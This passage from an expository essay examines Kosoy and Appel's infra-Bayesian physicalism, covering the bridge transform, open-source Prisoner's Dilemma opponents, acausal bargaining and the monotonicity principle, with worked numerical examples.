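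3. Together these give *u*(on) ≤ 0.3 and *u*(off) ≤ 0.2, so the program fails to run with probability at most 0.5.

The limit is the same if the true output is 1. Kosoy and Appel prove that, in general, the highest probability that a program with two outputs isn't running is 1 − *d*, where *d* is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions. Here *d* = ½(|0.8 − 0.3| + |0.2 − 0.7|) = 0.5.

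This is only an upper limit. A distribution in which the program always runs also passes the test, since changing its output to 1 deletes every case. The agent can therefore conclude that the program runs with probability at least 0.5, but never that it doesn't run. Kosoy and Appel accept this because a closer look at the world might reveal further details that depend on the program.

The definition also requires each hypothesis to be a set of distributions. If the agent were already certain that the output is 0, its hypothesis would exclude every case with output 1. Step 2 would then force *u* to be zero, and the program would count as running no matter how the lamp behaved. In a comment on the original post, Kosoy says that if you ask whether the universe is running 2 + 2, the answer is always yes.

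### The argument from a sufficient prior

When Filan asked whether this theory would help with open-source game theory, Kosoy said that she had no good solution for such games yet, but didn't think physicalism was the missing part. Her argument has four premises:

1. Several Cartesian agents can interact with one another.
2. Infra-Bayesianism already deals with environments that contain predictors of the agent.
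3. What physicalism adds is mostly "similar to having a better prior".
4. A first analysis can simply assume a prior that contains all the hypotheses it needs.

As far as Kosoy could tell, an initial investigation of open-source games should therefore be possible without physicalism. She limited this claim to that early stage.

The program game supports the first premise. Its definition includes source code, outputs and payoffs, but not the machines that run the programs. A Cartesian hypothesis can also describe an opponent that responds to more than the agent's actions. Kosoy and Appel use *laws*, which assign a set of distributions to each complete policy the agent might follow, so the environment can depend on what the agent would do in situations that never arise.

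However, a policy leaves out some of what a reader of code can see. CliqueBot responds to spacing, and FairBot responds to whether a proof of cooperation exists, so each can treat two programs with the same policy differently. An agent choosing its action can treat its own text as fixed, so CliqueBot's response to that text is one more fact about the opponent. FairBot is harder to handle because the agent may not know whether its own cooperation is provable. The agent's hypotheses then have to cover that logical fact too. They can do so if the agent has a computer to experiment with, so neither case requires a theory of physics.

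### Running in two places

Filan objected that a physicalist agent looks for the places where its program is running, and in an open-source game the program seems to be running on both the agent's machine and the opponent's. He added that the opponent might be reasoning about the program without running it. Kosoy agreed that there was a connection but doubted it was very important, because infra-Bayesianism can already describe a world that contains predictors of the agent.

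The bridge transform can be applied to the opponent's move alone. The last column shows the least probability with which the opponent's machine counts as running the agent's program:

| Opponent | Cooperates if the agent's program cooperates | Cooperates if the agent's program defects | Overlap | Runs the agent's program with probability at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DefectBot** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
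| **Coin-flipper** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| **Matcher** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Does the opposite of what it predicts** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Matcher that is right 80 per cent of the time** | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The test measures whether the opponent's action depends on the agent's, so an opponent that always does the opposite of the agent counts as fully as one that always matches it. How the opponent makes its prediction doesn't matter either. If FairBot cooperates exactly when the agent does, the agent's program counts as running inside FairBot, even though FairBot only searches for a proof and never executes the program. The test therefore doesn't preserve Filan's distinction between executing a program and reasoning about it.

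DefectBot's zero is only a lower limit, because a machine that always defects might still simulate the agent and store the result. Its memory would then depend on the agent's program even though its move wouldn't, and the program would count as running under a hypothesis that described the memory.

The table also supports Kosoy's reply. Against the 80 per cent matcher, cooperating earns 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 on average and defecting earns 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8, so the agent should cooperate. This calculation uses the probabilities in the second and third columns, which the agent needs before it can apply the bridge transform. The last column doesn't affect the decision, because an agent that already knows how the opponent's move depends on its own can choose without working out where its program is running.

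Whether a program runs in one place or two makes no difference to a physicalist agent. In this theory, the universe either runs a program on a given input or doesn't, and the number of copies has no meaning. Kosoy defends this by arguing that there is no clear boundary between two copies and one. Her examples are two servers in separate rooms, two in the same room, and one computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors.

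### An offer that never comes

The second premise is weaker than the first. Infra-Bayesianism has a guarantee for repeated problems that satisfy pseudocausality, but some games with visible code don't.

Suppose an opponent reads the agent's code and offers to play only if it predicts that the agent will cooperate. An agent that would cooperate gets the offer and earns 3, while one that would defect gets no offer and earns 1 elsewhere. If the opponent falsely predicted that a cooperative agent would defect, it would make no offer, so nothing would ever contradict the prediction, as in the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The infra-Bayesian agent is therefore indifferent between the two policies.

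A physicalist hypothesis can instead link the offer to what the agent's program outputs when it receives an offer. If the opponent works out this output before deciding, the program is running on that input in the opponent's machine, even if no real offer follows. Under this hypothesis, if the program cooperates on that input, the opponent makes the offer. The agent therefore has a reason to cooperate that doesn't depend on contradicting a false prediction.

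Kosoy and Appel restrict these suppositions. An agent may treat an output as its own choice only if its memories are real, meaning that the universe has also run its program at every earlier step of the remembered history. An opponent might start the agent's program in the middle, with invented memories of a betrayal, to see whether it retaliates. The agent doesn't treat that simulation's output as its own choice. But if the opponent runs the program from the beginning, giving it one observation at a time and recording its true responses, the resulting history counts as real. Without this rule the agent could never trust its memory, so it couldn't learn.

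The Cartesian results about predictors don't automatically carry over to the published physicalist theory. Kosoy and Appel prove that the two theories agree when the environment responds only to actions the agent has actually taken. With a predictor, they can disagree if the agent is *selfish*, meaning that it cares only about its own experiences. A selfish agent that the predictor simulates may count what happens in the simulation as happening to it. Kosoy and Appel think agents with other goals can avoid this, but they leave the proof to later work.

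### Who supplies the prior

Kosoy and Appel give the third premise some support. They write that, for a selfish agent, one can reinterpret the physicalist theory as a Cartesian theory with a peculiar prior, but describing that prior requires the agent's own source code. If the code is 10,000 bits long, an ordinary simplicity prior reduces the weight of hypotheses that include it by a factor of about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and a Cartesian agent would need a great deal of data to overcome this. They suggest measuring simplicity relative to the agent's own code, so that a hypothesis could refer to the code in few bits. Even then, they conclude, "you still need physicalism for the analysis".

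This is consistent with what Kosoy told Filan, because the two statements concern different tasks. Kosoy and Appel ask what an agent in the physical world would come to believe. Kosoy makes the same point near the end of the interview, when she says that a Cartesian agent with a computer might discover physicalist hypotheses by itself, but a theorist who ignored this would misjudge which hypothesis the agent ends up with. In the program game, a theorist can instead choose the agent's hypotheses and ask what follows from them.

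The fourth premise has the same limit. A sufficient prior shows how an agent with suitable beliefs would act, but not how an agent could come to have them. If the theorist writes down a hypothesis that the opponent cooperates exactly when the agent does, the agent only has to do the arithmetic. The players with reflective oracles have a similar problem, because their prior contains every opponent they need only on the assumption that they all share one oracle.

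Physicalism doesn't fill this gap either. Kosoy tells Filan that a physicalist agent should start with a prior that leaves open how computations and physics are connected, and let evidence narrow it down. The agent still has to learn how the text of its opponent's program relates to the program's behaviour. Of the four demands on a prior, physicalism helps most with beliefs about computations the agent hasn't run and with suppositions about its own output.

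### When the code on display isn't the code that runs

The rules of the program game guarantee that each player runs the program its opponent reads. Outside the game, a machine can display one program and run another, so an agent that reads a matcher's code may be facing DefectBot.

Let *w* be the probability that the displayed code is genuine, and suppose that otherwise the machine runs DefectBot. If the agent cooperates, it earns 3 against the matcher and 0 against DefectBot, an average of 3*w*. If it defects, it earns 1 against either, so it should cooperate if *w* is above ⅓.

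The bridge transform determines which programs a machine is running under each hypothesis, but not which hypothesis is true. If the display is genuine, the opponent's machine runs the agent's program, and if it is false, the opponent's move doesn't depend on that program. Both hypotheses predict the same display, so reading it doesn't change their relative weights. The agent needs other evidence, such as an inspection of the hardware or a record of how often similar displays turned out to be genuine.

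A Cartesian agent can use the same evidence. It can have one hypothesis in which displays are reliable and another in which they aren't, and learn from many opponents which is closer to the truth. But it lacks a principled starting weight for each hypothesis. A physicalist simplicity prior might provide one, based on how complicated each kind of machine is. Kosoy describes to Filan how one could construct such a prior, but Kosoy and Appel don't define one and list it as a direction for future research.

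### Trade between universes

Kosoy makes an exception for *acausal bargaining*, in which two agents reach a deal although neither can affect or observe the other. They may be too far apart to exchange signals, or in separate universes. In her example, one agent likes apples but lives in a universe better suited to bananas, and the other is in the opposite situation. Each can infer that the other exists and is reasoning about it. If each cares about fruit in the other universe, both gain if each grows the fruit the other likes.

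Suppose the first agent prefers apples and the second prefers bananas, and each can grow either one unit of its own favourite fruit or three units of the other's. Let *w* be the weight the first agent gives to a universe containing a partner that grows apples exactly when the first agent grows bananas. For the first agent, growing apples is worth 1 and growing bananas is worth 3*w*, so it should grow bananas if *w* is above ⅓.

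The threshold is the same as for the suspicious display, but here the agent can't correct its weight by experience. In an ordinary open-source game, the agent can read its opponent's code, and later games provide evidence about how such opponents behave. In acausal bargaining, the agent can never observe whether its partner exists or did its part, so the decision depends entirely on the weight the prior gives to other universes and the agents in them. Kosoy told Filan that physicalism "definitely becomes important" for such questions.

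Physicalism lets the agent pose the question. The partner's choice depends on what the agent's program does, so by the bridge transform the partner's universe is running that program and is therefore one of the places where the agent finds itself. The agent can more or less ignore a universe in which nothing depends on its program. But without an agreed prior over physical hypotheses, the theory doesn't determine whether *w* is above or below ⅓.

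### Why more programs can only be better

The original theory places a strange restriction on what an agent can want. A physicalist agent's losses depend on which programs the universe runs and what they output, not directly on physical objects. For example, an agent that wants paperclips wants the universe to run computations that simulate a world containing paperclips. The *monotonicity principle* requires that running more programs never increases the loss.

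The restriction follows from the one-sided result in the lamp example. The agent can never rule out that a program is running. If it wanted a program not to run, its worst case would be that the program runs, whatever it did, so the preference couldn't guide its choices.

In a comment on the original post, Kosoy illustrates the principle with a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. The agent must rank having neither as the worst outcome and having both as the best. For any selfish agent, death is the worst outcome and another copy of itself can never be bad, so a threat to run extra simulations of it, however unpleasant, gives it no reason to comply.

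People don't seem to be like this, since they can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel list four possible responses, starting with the one they find most plausible:

- Humans aren't perfect physicalists, and evolution gave them no reason to be.
- Something is wrong with the theory.
- Nobody can be certain that death is the end, and the small chance of an afterlife makes death seem better than the worst case.
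- The strange consequences are correct, and people should accept them.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) takes the second course. It calls the monotonicity requirement the biggest limitation of the earlier theory and presents new definitions that remove it. Kosoy has described a modification of this kind, in which a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must. In the lamp example, the program would then run with probability exactly 0.5 rather than at least 0.5. She still thinks the old principle reflects a fact about learning: an agent can learn that a program is running, but can't become confident that one isn't.

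The restriction has little effect on the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the payoffs come from a table. It matters more if the opponent simulates the agent and the agent cares about what its simulated copies experience. A Cartesian analysis of open-source games avoids the issue because it defines losses over the agent's actions and observations and doesn't restrict what the agent may dislike.

### Kosoy's later remarks

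In 2024 Kosoy wrote that infra-Bayesian physicalism requires a weaker condition than pseudocausality, so it should cover more problems with predictors. These might include cases like the opponent that makes an offer only to cooperative agents. She noted that nobody had yet described how physicalist agents learn in such problems, and she has since proposed a definition of successful learning for these agents.

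Under that definition, an agent first runs computational experiments, such as simulations of its possible plans, without contact with the outside world. It then produces a program that acts in the world. Such an agent could play many imagined games before one real game, much as in Demski's idea of logical time. The definition makes the agent ignore side effects of the experiments, because an agent that took them into account couldn't experiment freely.

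In a review of the work on haggling, Kosoy hoped that a theorem about haggling in repeated games could be combined with physicalism to cover more unusual cases, such as one-shot games with transparent source code. She also wrote that her theory of single agents was close to having the right form, but that she was still very uncertain about what a theory of several agents should look like.

These remarks leave her order of work as it was in 2022: study Cartesian agents in a simple setting first, then extend the results. But they move the one-shot game with visible code from the first stage to the second. In 2022 she expected a Cartesian analysis to be enough for a first understanding of that game. In the later plan, Cartesian agents haggle in repeated games without seeing each other's code, and physicalism helps extend the result to a one-shot game in which they do see it. This weakens the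 prediction that physicalism would add little to the study of such games. It doesn't refute the argument from a sufficient prior, which is only that a theorist may begin by assuming the right hypotheses. The extension also depends on a theorem about haggling that nobody has yet proved.
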